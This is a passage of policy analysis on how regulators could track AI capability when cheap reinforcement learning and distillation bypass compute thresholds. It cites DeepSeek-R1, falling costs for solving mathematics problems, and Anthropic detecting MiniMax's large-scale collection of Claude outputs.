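Reasoning models are a harder case because the crucial training stage used so little compute. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used less than 1% of 10^26 FLOP, and its pre-training also used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would have had to test what the model could do and count further training on existing models as well as new pre-training runs.

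If advances come from cheap resources, regulators would also have to follow what ordinary budgets can buy. They could repeat a leading result every year with the best hardware and methods available, and record the cost. For example, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December to answer the same share. The price per token had risen, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

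Some groups catch up by training on the answers of a stronger model, and the company selling access to that model can see signs of this. Anthropic found that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Denain and Wu. Regulators could require companies to report collection on that scale, which would give some warning of a cheap advance even when nobody had bought many chips.
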